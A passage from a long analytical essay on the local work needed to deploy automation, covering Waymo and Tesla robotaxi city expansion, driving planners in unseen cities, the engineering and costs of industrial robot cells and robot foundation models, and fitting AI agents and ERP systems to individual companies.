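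Dallas and San Antonio got their first public riders on the same day, but Dallas opened to everyone after five months and San Antonio after nearly eight. San Diego and Tampa took only six weeks. The number of cars may affect the wait as much as the state of the software does, since a company with few cars has a reason to keep a waiting list. Waymo had about 3,000 robotaxis in June 2026, according to Electrek (2026), and over 4,000 in November, according to Schock.

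Company announcements should also be read with care. Waymo wrote in July 2026 that anyone could order a ride in "over 10 cities". Quartz (2026) listed 11 cities in Waymo's service at the time, but two of these were not yet open to everyone. Dallas opened to everyone in August (Waymo, 2026) and San Antonio in October.

The choice of city makes a large difference. Waymo announced plans for Detroit, San Diego and Las Vegas in November 2025, but Detroit was not among the four cities that went driverless the following July, nor among the 14 with public riders in September. Winter weather is one possible reason, but demand, permits or a shortage of cars could also explain it. Most of the cities Waymo opened in 2026 are warm ones in Texas and Florida. Denver opened in September, so it is not yet clear how the service will cope with a snowy winter there.

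Foreign cities take even longer. Waymo planned in April 2025 to start collecting data in Tokyo with people at the wheel, and 17 months later it still had no public service there. The 2028 goal for Toronto allows at least 14 months from the announcement. The short American intervals may therefore reflect how similar American cities are more than how fast Waymo can enter any city.

If Waymo kept opening cities at its January to September 2026 pace of about 12 a year, it would take about 30 years to reach the rest of the nearly 400 metropolitan areas in the United States. If the yearly number doubled every year, it would take about five years. But over half of Americans live in the 50 largest areas, and Waymo could reach 50 areas in three years at the 2026 pace.

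Expanding within a city takes less local work than launching in a new one, because the depots and the relationships with officials already exist. In late October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in about a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. The average of about 50 square miles per city is roughly the size of its entire service area in Houston.

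### The dispute over maps and sensors

Some of Waymo's local work follows from how it built its system. Tesla, Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Tesla's uses only cameras. If such a network has learned general driving skills, it should be able to handle an unfamiliar street as a human visitor does, without anyone surveying it first.

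Waymo disagrees on both the sensors and the network. Cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures shapes to the millimetre, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company had compared combinations of these sensors in training and found visibility far better with all three. He also said that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet Waymo's safety bar "at the scale that we operate". In Waymo's design, a separate program checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

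Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since stricter standards would favour the company with the most driving data. It also gave no figures for the sensor comparison. The technical gap is narrower than the slogans suggest. Waymo trains its own model end to end, though the model also produces explicit objects and lanes that another program can inspect. Axios concludes that Waymo's experience gives its argument weight without settling the debate, which seems fair.

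The amount of work per site depends mainly on how well a network drives in places nobody has prepared. Wayve has tested this more widely than anyone, with drives in 500 cities that it described in 2025 as its AI-500 roadshow. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, interpret the results as evidence that a large model can transfer to cities similar enough to those in its training data, but that cities with distinctly different traffic still require recordings of local driving. A test drive with someone ready to take over is also far easier than running a driverless service, so Wayve's 500 cities and Waymo's 14 are not comparable.

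### Tesla's tenfold expansion in Houston

Tesla's commercial service started in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in each car and added some rides without one in January 2026, according to the timeline in *Tesla Robotaxi Tracker* (2026) by Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories. Also in January, Tesla set a target of opening in seven new cities by the end of June, Teslarati (2026) reported. Only Dallas and Houston opened in time. Miami followed on 3 July and Orlando and Tampa later that month, while Las Vegas and Phoenix were still listed as coming in late October.

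Tesla started small in Houston, with about 24 square miles of suburbs nearly 14 miles from downtown, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). On 26 October 2026, it enlarged the area from about 25 to 254 square miles in one step, according to IT之家's *造型像火箭！特斯拉休斯顿Robotaxi服务范围扩至10倍* (2026). The new area holds about 1.2 million people and surrounds most of Waymo's 49 square miles. Two weeks later Tesla opened in San Antonio, its eighth city by Schock's count, with 274 square miles from the first day.

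Judged by how long its service areas take to grow, Tesla's local work has shrunk fast. Its Austin area took nearly a year to grow from 20 to 245 square miles, according to Electrek's *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences* (2026). Its Houston area reached a similar size in six months, and its San Antonio area started at about that size.

But a company can enlarge its service area on a map without adding any cars. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, counted only 34 Teslas for the entire new Houston area, or one for every 7.5 square miles. On the morning of the San Antonio launch, Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced site that follows these fleets, had not yet recorded any Tesla robotaxis there. In November, the site listed 666 Tesla vehicles in total.

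Passengers also dispute how much of the area Tesla serves. Ethan McKanna, who created Robotaxi Tracker and worked at Tesla in the summer of 2026, visited Houston the day after the expansion. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* that McKanna could not get a pickup through the app in downtown Houston, well inside the boundary, and that the app quoted about 40 minutes in the car for a two-block trip. McKanna acknowledges that operators seldom serve every street in their advertised areas, but calls Houston "by far the most egregious" case he has seen.

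Koby Pierce, a Tesla fan, measured the gap by checking where the app would accept a booking. Schock gives the results for four Texan cities:

| City | Share of the advertised area that riders could book |
|---|---|
| Dallas | 78% |
| Houston | 74% |
| Fort Worth | 73% |
| Austin | 59% |

The gaps are often airports, railway crossings, parks and thinly populated land, so they affect fewer people than their size suggests. In Austin, the 59 per cent of the area where riders can book holds 83 per cent of its residents. By Pierce's figure, riders in Houston could book in about 188 square miles, which is still nearly four times Waymo's area.

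The expansion therefore supports part of Tesla's case, because a company that had to survey each street in detail beforehand would find it hard to add 229 square miles to one city at once. But the blocked railway crossings and airports suggest that somebody at Tesla still decides, place by place, where the cars may stop. Tesla's Houston fleet had driven only about 226,000 driverless miles by mid-October, all before the expansion, which is little evidence of how the cars cope with downtown. A later section covers how many miles of evidence a new area needs.

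### How planners perform in an unseen city

Academic experiments study driving separately from fleets and marketing. Most test a planner, the part of the system that decides where the car should go, given the positions of the road and other vehicles. Many planners learn by imitating recorded human driving. In a zero-shot test, researchers train a planner on some cities and test it in another without any adjustment. The change of city is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

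A planner can perform much worse in a new city. *Shift & Drift*, a benchmark from July 2026, tests planners in closed-loop simulation. In its results, an imitation-based model called Diffusion Planner scored 89.87 on new scenes from the regions where it had trained, but only 21.50 in Munich, where it met complicated encounters with pedestrians that its training data lacked. Planners with quite different designs score almost alike on familiar regions, so the usual tests don't reveal the problem.

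The training method made a large difference. CaRL, a planner that learned by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning), scored 72.57 on the benchmark's unfamiliar scenes, 24.5 points more than the next best planner, which follows hand-written rules.

Easier tests show smaller losses. *RoCA* (2025) moved a planner called SparseDrive from Boston to Singapore and measured how far its planned path lay from the one a human driver took. The average gap was 0.544 metres without adjustment and 0.492 metres with a training method designed to make planners more robust. The method also reduced planned collisions from 0.114 to 0.096 per cent. This kind of test is easier because the car always continues from the recorded human position, so errors don't add up as they do in a closed-loop test or on a road.

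Training on more cities helps even in a city left out of the training. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) slightly adjusted an existing planner on three cities, then tested it on a fourth. When the fourth city was Singapore, the sideways error fell from 8.64 to 5.60 metres even though cars there drive on the left, but 5.60 metres is still more than the width of a lane.

Another approach is to generate synthetic driving data for the new city. *CityGen* (2026) uses an image generator to create driving scenes in the style of the target city from its high-definition map. The method reduces the need for local recordings but depends on having that map.

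### Learning a city from its map

NOMAD, a method Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, is the most complete attempt so far to replace local driving data with simulation. In their main experiment, they move a planner from Boston to Singapore in four steps.

1. They train a planner to imitate human drivers in Boston, using 3,200 recorded scenes of nine seconds each, or eight hours of driving.
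2. They build a simulator from Singapore's lane map, its speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. A simple program places cars on the map and gives each one a destination. It makes eight versions of each stretch of road, for 25,600 scenes in all.
3. Copies of the planner drive all the cars at once and learn by trial and error, a method known as self-play. A car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
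4. A penalty discourages the planner from drifting too far from its Boston habits, so that it keeps driving like a person.

In symbols, the planner maximises

J = R − 0.08 × D

where R stands for what it earns from the points and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its choices have moved from those of the original Boston planner. Without D, the planner would still learn to reach its destinations, but in ways that look less human.

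The table shows how often a car reached its destination in Singapore and how closely its driving resembled that of people there, as measured by a standard realism score.

| Planner | Reached destination | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 19% | 0.61 |
| Boston planner, unchanged | 42% | 0.68 |
| Planner that imitated Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Human paths, in the planner's coarse steps | 88% | 0.81 |

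NOMAD used no recordings of Singapore drivers and still beat the planner that learned from eight hours of them. Eight hours is very little data for imitation learning, so a company with thousands of hours of local recordings would do much better than 55 per cent. But when Wang and colleagues combined the Singapore recordings with self-play, the results were only slightly better than NOMAD's.

Most of the gain came from the car staying on the road. The share of attempts in which it left the road fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent, and the share with a collision fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. In one example of the opposite transfer, the planner trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston and crashed head-on within four seconds. After adaptation it kept to the right.

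Much of the improvement depended on the local map. When the researchers ran the same self-play only on Boston's streets, the planner improved much less in Singapore. This supports Waymo's view that maps are valuable, but a lane map costs much less than a survey with laser scanners. Wang and colleagues describe lane maps as widely available and inexpensive.

The computation took 72 hours on a single data-centre graphics chip, which would cost a few hundred dollars at most to rent. If that carried over to real cars, adapting the planner would be a trivial part of entering a city. But the simulation gives the planner the exact positions of other cars, so it does not test how well cameras or lidar see in a new place. It also contains no local courtesies such as a wave or a flash of the headlights, and features missing from the map, such as kerbside parking, are missing from the training too.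 Wang and colleagues do not claim that the result is ready for roads, and a collision in 0.7 per cent of nine-second scenes is roughly one every 20 minutes of driving.

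## Industrial robots and the engineering of each work cell

Factories differ from one another more than city streets do, which have similar lanes, signs and traffic lights from one city to the next. One factory stamps door hinges and another packs frozen fish, and even plants that make the same product may lay out their lines differently. Buyers of robot arms therefore usually hire a system integrator, a firm that designs and installs a working system from other firms' products. Most robot projects involve one, according to the trade article *Time and Money*.

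### From an arm to a working cell

On its own, a robot arm only moves its tip through a series of positions. Suppose a manufacturer wants one to take steel brackets from a bin, load them into a milling machine and stack the finished pieces.

The integrator starts with a task study. Engineers time the job as people do it now, look at how the brackets arrive, and agree with the factory on the pace and on what counts as a good part. This takes two to four weeks, according to *Robots in Manufacturing*, an engineering firm's guide.

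Then they design a gripper whose fingers hold the bracket firmly without scratching it, and fixtures that keep every bracket in the same spot while the machine cuts. The same firm's *Industrial Robot Integration* advises looking at the product first, because a flat surface to grip or a consistent reference edge can make a fixture unnecessary.

A conventionally programmed arm goes to the same point every time, so something such as a tray or vibrating feeder has to put each bracket there, unless a camera finds the bracket in the bin and corrects the arm's path. The program sets the path, speed and grip, and what happens when the arm misses a bracket or the bin is empty.

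The arm must also exchange signals with the milling machine. If the arm reaches in before the door opens, or the machine starts cutting before the arm leaves, something breaks. Engineers usually add a small industrial computer to coordinate the two.

After the guarding and risk assessment (covered later in this section), the integrator runs trial production in its own workshop, and again after installing the cell in the factory, to show that the cell meets the agreed targets. According to HowToRobot's *Robot price*, complex applications can vastly increase the cost of this custom engineering and testing.

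The robot arm arrives within weeks. Tooling, programming, safety checks and operator training take up the rest of the schedule, and *Robots in Manufacturing* warns that plants that plan only for the hardware miss their payback estimate by a year.

### What the arm costs and what the rest costs

*Industrial Robot Integration* gives a typical split. The table adds the middle of each range and the totals.

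| Part of the cell | Share of installed cost | Typical spend | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and controller | 30–40% | $40,000–90,000 | $65,000 |
| Gripper and tooling | 10–20% | $12,000–40,000 | $26,000 |
| Fixtures and part feeding | 10–15% | $10,000–30,000 | $20,000 |
| Guarding and safety scanners | 8–12% | $8,000–25,000 | $16,500 |
| Controls, integration, programming | 25–35% | $35,000–80,000 | $57,500 |
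| Trial running and training | 5–8% | $6,000–15,000 | $10,500 |
| Whole cell | | $111,000–280,000 | $195,500 |

The robot arm accounts for about a third of the cost. The last two parts, which are mostly skilled labour, make up 30–43 per cent, and some of the spending on grippers and fixtures also goes to design.

Other estimates are similar but vary with the task. An integrator's page, *Why Purchase Price Is Just the Starting Point*, puts a typical welding or assembly cell at two to four times the price of the robot, including tooling, safety equipment and peripherals but not integration. Automation World's *Robotic Welding Cells* gives a range of $120,000 to more than $500,000 for a complete welding cell and describes poor integration as a bigger risk than the price. These are all trade rules of thumb, some from firms that sell the work, so they are much weaker evidence than the solar cost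 surveys.

Many arms cost less than the guide assumes. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, valued the world's robot installations at $16.7 billion in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026). Francis (2025) reported in *Global robot demand in factories ‘doubles over 10 years’* that factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, so the average was about $31,000 each. If a $31,000 arm replaced the one in the guide's cell and nothing else changed, the arm's share of the total cost would fall from a third to about a fifth, and engineering's share would rise.

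### Why short production runs suffer

The $195,500 cell adds about 20 cents to the cost of each part over a run of a million parts, but nearly $20 over a run of 10,000.

Suppose a worker who costs $30 an hour handles one part a minute, so that labour costs 50 cents per part. A cell that matches that pace and needs no attention pays for itself after about 391,000 parts, or some 20 months of two-shift work. Even if the robot arm were free, the cell would have to handle 261,000 parts to pay for itself.

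A factory can reuse the arm and the guards for its next product, but it may have to pay again for the gripper, fixtures, controls, programming and trial running, which total $114,000 at the midpoints of the ranges. Over a run of 10,000 parts, that is $11.40 per part, still far more than the labour saved. This is the same threshold as in the earlier section, measured in parts instead of employees, and it explains why a workshop that changes products every few weeks may leave a robot it already owns idle.

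The industries that buy the most robots mostly have long production runs. In China, electronics makers installed 96,400 robots in 2025, car makers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Together they accounted for 72 per cent of the country's total. In the United States, the car industry installed 13,500 of about 38,000 robots, according to the preliminary count in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

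These figures count robots by industry, not by company size. For small companies, the best source here is an older study commissioned by NIST, the US standards agency, *Economic Analysis of Technology Infrastructure Needs for Advanced Manufacturing* (2016). Its interviewees described a lack of skilled workers and technical knowledge as a barrier, especially for small and medium-sized manufacturers. Robot makers also used different programming languages, so a technician who could program one brand had to learn a new language for another. One interviewee said there are hundreds of thousands of small fabricators, each of which might buy only one or two robots.

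The study estimated that better shared tools, such as standard interfaces, simpler programming and methods for assessing risk, would save American manufacturers about $40 billion a year, or 5 per cent of their production costs. The estimate is based on companies' guesses, so it is only a rough indication of how much integration problems were costing them.

The number of industrial robots has grown steadily since then. Factories had five million working in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That is growth of about 10 per cent a year, the rate described as a "dramatic takeoff" in a forecast quoted in the NIST study. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59 per cent of them in China.

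### A safety assessment for every application

The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. One covers the arm and applies to its manufacturer. The other applies to whoever puts the cell together and covers the complete application, including the gripper, part, fixtures, neighbouring machines and people nearby. The 2025 revision of both parts added limits on force and pressure for robots that share a space with people, which had been in a separate document. It also treats collaboration as a property of the application, not of the arm.

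Manufacturers sell light, slow arms called cobots for spaces that robots share with workers. *Robots in Manufacturing* says that a cobot is not automatically safe. Buyers sometimes assume that cobots need no further checks, but the danger can depend on what the arm carries. An arm carrying a foam block might bump a worker harmlessly, while the same arm on the same path could cut someone if it carried a sharp-edged sheet of steel.

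The integrator has to assess the risks of each new cell, even with an arm it has installed many times. Engineers list what could hurt someone during normal operation, cleaning and jams, and estimate how severe and how likely each injury is. They then change the design or add fences, light curtains (beams that stop the arm when a person crosses them), scanners and emergency stops until the remaining risk is acceptable. If a factory orders ten identical cells, most of the analysis carries over, but someone must still check what differs between them, such as a nearby forklift aisle.

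A work cell is harder to engineer when the robot chooses its own movements. Engineers can trace a fixed program's path in advance and place the fence around it. With a learned model, they have to allow for every position the arm can reach, or rely on a separate controller that limits the arm's speed and range.

### Replacing the program with a general model

A robot foundation model is a single network trained on data from many robots, tasks and places. The most common kind, a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Instead of programming positions, an engineer tells the robot what to do, or steers the arm remotely to record a few hours of demonstrations, then trains the model further on them. Because the model reacts to what the cameras show, parts do not have to be in exactly the same place each time, so some fixtures and feeders may become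 unnecessary.

In *π0.5* (2025), the start-up Physical Intelligence tested how well a robot model works in homes it was not trained in. The model learned from about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes, along with a much larger amount of data from other robots and the web. In three new homes, it consistently succeeded at putting dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. These tasks often lasted two to five minutes.

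A second experiment measured the value of local data. The researchers trained versions of the model on the same amount of data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in mock homes that were new to all of them. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version with 104 did about as well as a control trained on recordings from the test homes, so collecting data in those homes would have added almost nothing. This result depended on data from other robots, without which even the control did much worse. The model still failed on unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

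*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, tests the same idea with far more data. People used handheld grippers fitted with cameras to record over 100,000 hours of handling objects in homes, shops, factories and offices, with no robot present. The model learned to apply those skills with a robot arm from another 10,000 hours of data, mostly from real robots. Smaller versions of the model were tested on four household tidying tasks in rooms they had never seen, with no local adjustment. Success rose from 26 per cent without the handheld recordings to 53 per cent with 2,500 hours of them and 75 per cent with 20,000. Doubling the model's size raised it to 79 per cent.

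A new room therefore needs little or no local data if the task is familiar, but new tasks still need some. The table compares the two situations and includes a test from *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Test | Demonstrations for the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 4 familiar tasks, new rooms | none | 75–79% success |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 4 new tasks | about 9 hours per task | 75% success |
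| π0.5 | the same 4 new tasks | about 9 hours per task | 40% success |
| π0.5 | 19 tabletop tasks | 10 hours per task | 47.75 points of 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | the same 19 tasks | none | 80.5 points of 100 |

One person could make nine or ten hours of recordings within a week, even if each recorded hour took three hours of staff time. But another Xiaomi project that month, *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* (2026), collected about 40 hours for each task. Xiaomi also tried each new task only ten times, so the 75 per cent success rate could plausibly be anything from 60 to 86 per cent, although the gap to π0.5 is too large to be due to chance.

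The success rates are a bigger obstacle than the recordings. A cell that handles one part a minute and succeeds 75 per cent of the time fails 15 times an hour. Even at 99 per cent, someone has to step in about every hour and forty minutes.

### A language model at the controls

GPT-6 Astra, in the last row of the table, is OpenAI's general-purpose model and had no training for these tasks. Yuan and colleagues gave it software tools for the robot. The model looks at the camera images, writes short programs to locate objects, orders a movement, checks the result and tries again. It also received depth measurements, which π0.5 did not, so the comparison is somewhat uneven.

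Across the test's five categories, it scored highest on combining familiar steps in new ways, with 20 points out of 20, and lowest on tasks unlike any in the training set, with 8. In a separate simulated benchmark of 42 tasks, it succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks that depended on memory but only 21 per cent on tasks that demanded precision, which factory work often requires.

The model calculated distances from the exact positions and lens properties of the robot's cameras. The simulation supplied these details, but on a real site someone has to measure where the cameras are. Removing the depth measurements hardly changed the model's score (from 55.8 to 55.0), but removing the camera details as well cut it to 31.3.

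The model was also slow and expensive. An attempt at a simulated task cost $21.29 on average, and the model took about 43 minutes to reach an average score of 25 out of 100. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model whose weights anyone can download, cost $1.09 per attempt but scored 31.4, compared with 51.9 for GPT-6 Astra.

Driving a robot this way replaces a setup cost with a running cost. The $57,500 that the guide's cell needs for controls, integration and programming would pay for about 2,700 attempts at $21.29 each. A workshop making 200 of an item might accept that price per attempt if the robot were reliable and fast enough, but a car plant would not.

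Rewording a robot's instructions can also take the place of new data. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a reprint of an April 2026 news report, describes an early test in which a robot used an air fryer successfully 5 per cent of the time. After the researchers spent about half an hour improving the instructions, the success rate rose to 95 per cent. This is still skilled work at the site, but it takes much less time than the weeks an integrator spends.

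Even a perfect general model would remove only part of the cost of a cell. If it eliminated all spending on controls, integration and programming, a cell priced at the middle of the ranges would cost 29 per cent less and pay for itself after 276,000 parts instead of 391,000. If the robot could also handle everything with a standard gripper and no fixtures, the cell would pay for itself after 184,000 parts. The remaining $92,000 is for the arm, the guarding and the trial running. A general model could help most by letting one cell switch between many products at almost no cost. The products would then share the arm and the guards, which is the main way short runs could become profitable.

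### Pilots and production

Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let outside companies upload recordings to its service, train its latest model on them and run it on their own robots, rather than selling them finished cells. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the same loop for nearly every application: collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One early user, Almond, took four days to get its robot to remove rough edges from spacers that go into the robot itself. Physical Intelligence adds that some larger applications, such as warehouse automation or surgery, each require "an entire company", even if that company no longer has to develop the robot's intelligence from scratch.

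Results from the customers' own sites are limited. In February 2026, RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* reported on two of them. At a dry cleaner's, a laundry robot built by Weave Robotics worked autonomously 92 per cent of the time. In a warehouse, a robot from Ultra Robotics packed 165 items an hour. Weave folds laundry for paying customers, so this is more than a laboratory demonstration, but Physical Intelligence's own account mentions that remote specialists still intervene. If a robot needs help 8 per cent of the time, one specialist can look after twelve robots at most, and fewer if several get stuck at once. Both figures come from the companies involved and were reported without the cost or the number of robots.

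Investors expect much more. In late October 2026, Physical Intelligence was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, though it had no revenue yet (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

Humanoid robots, which could in theory fit into workplaces built for people without new fixtures, are at a similar stage. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* listed an 18-month test of Agility Robotics' Digit humanoid on aircraft inspections at a US Air Force base, which it called the company's first new test deployment since it went public.

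Robots that move goods without handling each item are already widely used. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 per cent more than the year before. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). A cart that drives between shelves needs a map of the building and rules for sharing the aisles, but no custom gripper or fixtures, and the whole fleet uses the same map.

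The International Federation of Robotics forecasts 655,000 new industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7 per cent a year. It says that easier programming and integration are already reducing deployment costs and bringing in new groups of customers. But it still forecasts slower growth than the 11 per cent of 2025, so it does not expect general models to speed up installation much before the end of the decade.

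## Business software, AI agents and the work of fitting them to one company

A vendor can take seconds to deliver an invoice-processing AI agent to any company, and the agent needs no gripper or safety fence. It still has to be fitted to the company's own records, rules and habits. Businesses have done this kind of work with every generation of computing since the mainframe, and economists have shown how much of the cost comes after the purchase.

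### Co-invention

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, use "co-invention" to mean the experimenting users have to do before a new technology is worth much to them. They study the move from mainframes, large central computers that ran a company's main programs, to client/server systems, in which desktop PCs share the work with smaller central machines. In the late 1980s, technologists expected large organisations to switch quickly.

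Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 American computing centres, close to 60 per cent of the country's large-scale users, from 1989 to 1994. They knew which machines each centre ran and which programs its managers thought important, so they could test several theories about which centres would switch from mainframes first. The evidence favoured the theory that co-invention was the obstacle, which implied that the centres with the most complicated systems would switch last because they had the most to rebuild. A popular rival theory held that these centres would switch first, because they were the unhappiest with their mainframes and had the most to gain. The evidence also did not support two other common explanations, that IBM and its rivals had locked their customers in and that computing departments were delaying the switch to protect their own expertise.

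This complicates the earlier threshold rule that large sites adopt first. Larger companies tend to have more complex business software, so their setup costs are higher too. A bank that runs on programs it has written over forty years might gain more from AI agents than any other company and still adopt them late.

Changing how people work can take longer than changing the programs. *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt's review of the evidence from around 2000, retells the case of a medical products manufacturer given the pseudonym MacroMed. The company bought computer-controlled machines that could switch quickly between products. Its workers had learned on the old equipment that every changeover reduced output, so they avoided changeovers on the new machines too, and half-finished stock piled up. Management eventually moved the equipment to a new plant and staffed it with a handpicked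 young crew who hardly knew the old routines. Productivity rose so much that managers ordered the windows painted black to stop competitors looking in.

Organisational capital is economists' term for the skills, routines and structures that a company builds up around its technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimate that the usual statistics may understate the capital associated with computers by a factor of five or more, which would mean that companies have invested at least four unrecorded dollars for each dollar of computers recorded. *Intangible Assets* (Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson, 2002) groups organisational capital with other large assets that are hard to see, such as workers' education and companies' research.

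Economists disagree about the size of the multiple because they have to infer it, for example from how much more investors pay for companies that own more computers. Companies that investors already value highly can afford more computers, so a simple comparison overstates how much value the computers add. The economist Jason Cummins allowed for this and still found a sizeable return on the organisational capital that comes with information technology. But his estimate was imprecise and considerably smaller than earlier ones, so a factor of five may well be too high.

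The costs are clearer for the computing centres themselves. Bresnahan and Greenstein cite figures showing that hardware took between a fifth and a quarter of a typical centre's budget, an even smaller share than the robot arm's third of the cost of a work cell.

### Installing an enterprise resource planning system

The closest precedent for a company-wide AI system is enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which keeps a company's accounts, orders, stock and production in one shared set of records. Although the product is standard, its installation notoriously varies from company to company.

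NIBCO, an American maker of valves and pipe fittings, installed a company-wide software system in the late 1990s. *NIBCO's "Big Bang"*, by Brown and Vessey, describes how the company rejected its consultants' advice to install the system in stages and planned to switch on every module except human resources at once. It set a budget of $17 million and a deadline 15 months away, with 30 days' grace. Three managers led the project jointly. One was responsible for technology, and the other two for business processes and the effect of the change on staff.

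*Assessing the Financial Landscape* (Wyrobek and Lula, 2025) is the best recent source on how costs are split. It draws on a survey of 56 people directly involved in ERP projects at Polish companies, most of which had more than 200 employees.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Planned duration | about a year in 84% of cases |
| Took longer than planned | 65% |
| Went over budget | 49% |
| Had to move old data into the new system | 93% |
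| Share of the budget spent on moving data | usually 20–40%, sometimes half |
| Cost of implementation compared with the licence | 2 to 4 times, according to 77% |
| Total cost per user, with five years' maintenance | most often PLN 50,000–60,000 (about $15,000) |

Data migration is more than copying files, because old records seldom fit the new system. Suppose one department lists a customer as "Kowalski Sp. z o.o." and another as "Kowalski Krakow", with different credit limits. Somebody has to notice the duplicate, find out which limit is right and merge the two records. Respondents blamed more than half of all delays on this work. An older breakdown that Wyrobek and Lula quote puts data migration at only 2.5 per cent of the budget, so the share must depend heavily on how untidy the records are and on what analysts count as migration.

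Their figures give a rough estimate of the labour per site. If a project costs PLN 1 million and implementation costs four times as much as the licence, implementation accounts for PLN 800,000. At PLN 1,600 a day, the most common answer for a consultant's rate, that pays for 500 days, or a little over two person-years. This leaves out hardware and the hours of the company's own staff, but it is close to the two engineer-years per site in the earlier example.

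The survey covered only successful installations. About a quarter of the people invited declined because their companies had given up on the installation, mostly because of the cost.

Upkeep depends on how much a company has altered the standard product. By 2014, the network equipment maker Cisco had more than 2,500 customisations in its Oracle business software, half of which it estimated were unused, and 250 custom applications. It found that together these made its supply chain very hard to expand (Cisco 2014).

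When many customers share a connection, maintaining it costs much less per customer. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitt, the American hospital supplier Baxter spent $30 million on a system that let hospitals order electronically and about $3 million a year on running it. With 5,500 hospitals connected, that was about $550 a year per hospital. The yearly cost was 10 per cent of the setup cost, twice the ratio in the earlier example, although it includes running costs as well as skilled work.

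### Taking one agent through a company

Suppose a building-supplies wholesaler receives 6,000 invoices a month and wants an AI agent to check and pay them. The steps in this invented example follow the customer projects that vendors describe.

Engineers begin by choosing which tasks the AI will work on. The process OpenAI (2026) describes starts with a short diagnostic of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers and operating teams then help pick a few workflows. Invoices make a good first choice because there are many of them and a clerk can check each result. At five minutes an invoice, the wholesaler's clerks spend 500 hours a month on them.

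The agent needs its own account with its own limits. It might be allowed to read purchase orders and delivery notes and pay bills under $2,000, but not to change a supplier's bank details, because fraudsters divert payments that way. An agent that answers employees' questions needs finer limits, because what it may reveal depends on who is asking. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) cites evidence that most corporate connections to generative AI lack single sign-on, the common login through which a company controls what each employee can open. Where it is missing, somebody has to connect the agent to that login.

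The next step is connecting the data, since each invoice has to match an order in the purchasing system and a delivery in the warehouse system. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* relays how Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, does this. Its engineers install a layer of software that describes what the customer's data mean, link it to the databases, and publish a versioned map of how the records relate so that people can trace changes. The same untidy records make an ERP migration expensive, but a migration eventually retires the old systems, while an agent has to keep working with them as they change.

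Some rules appear in none of those systems. The wholesaler's senior clerk knows that one timber merchant always bills 3 per cent over the order, because timber comes in uneven lengths, and that the company accepts this. Another rule is in a spreadsheet that two people use. The engineers find these rules by sitting with the clerks and asking the reasons for their decisions. In TechTarget's *The rise of the AI forward-deployed engineer*, Ethan Barnes, who runs deployment at the automation company Eranova, says that undocumented processes and manual workarounds help determine whether a system gets beyond its pilot.

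Once the engineers know the rules, they have to decide where to keep them. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should put them in databases and ordinary programs that people can inspect, and use small language models only to turn documents into structured data. Their proof is of limited use because it compares this approach with a model that can't look anything up, unlike a typical company agent. The practical case is stronger, because if the 3 per cent allowance is a line in a table, the wholesaler can change it without altering the model and keep it when switching to a new model.

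The engineers then build a test set from the wholesaler's past invoices, with the right decision marked on each. A random selection would miss many of the unusual ones. If one invoice in 200 is a credit note that refers to two orders, a random sample of 200 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. So the engineers search for unusual invoices, and an experienced clerk decides the ones colleagues disagreed on.

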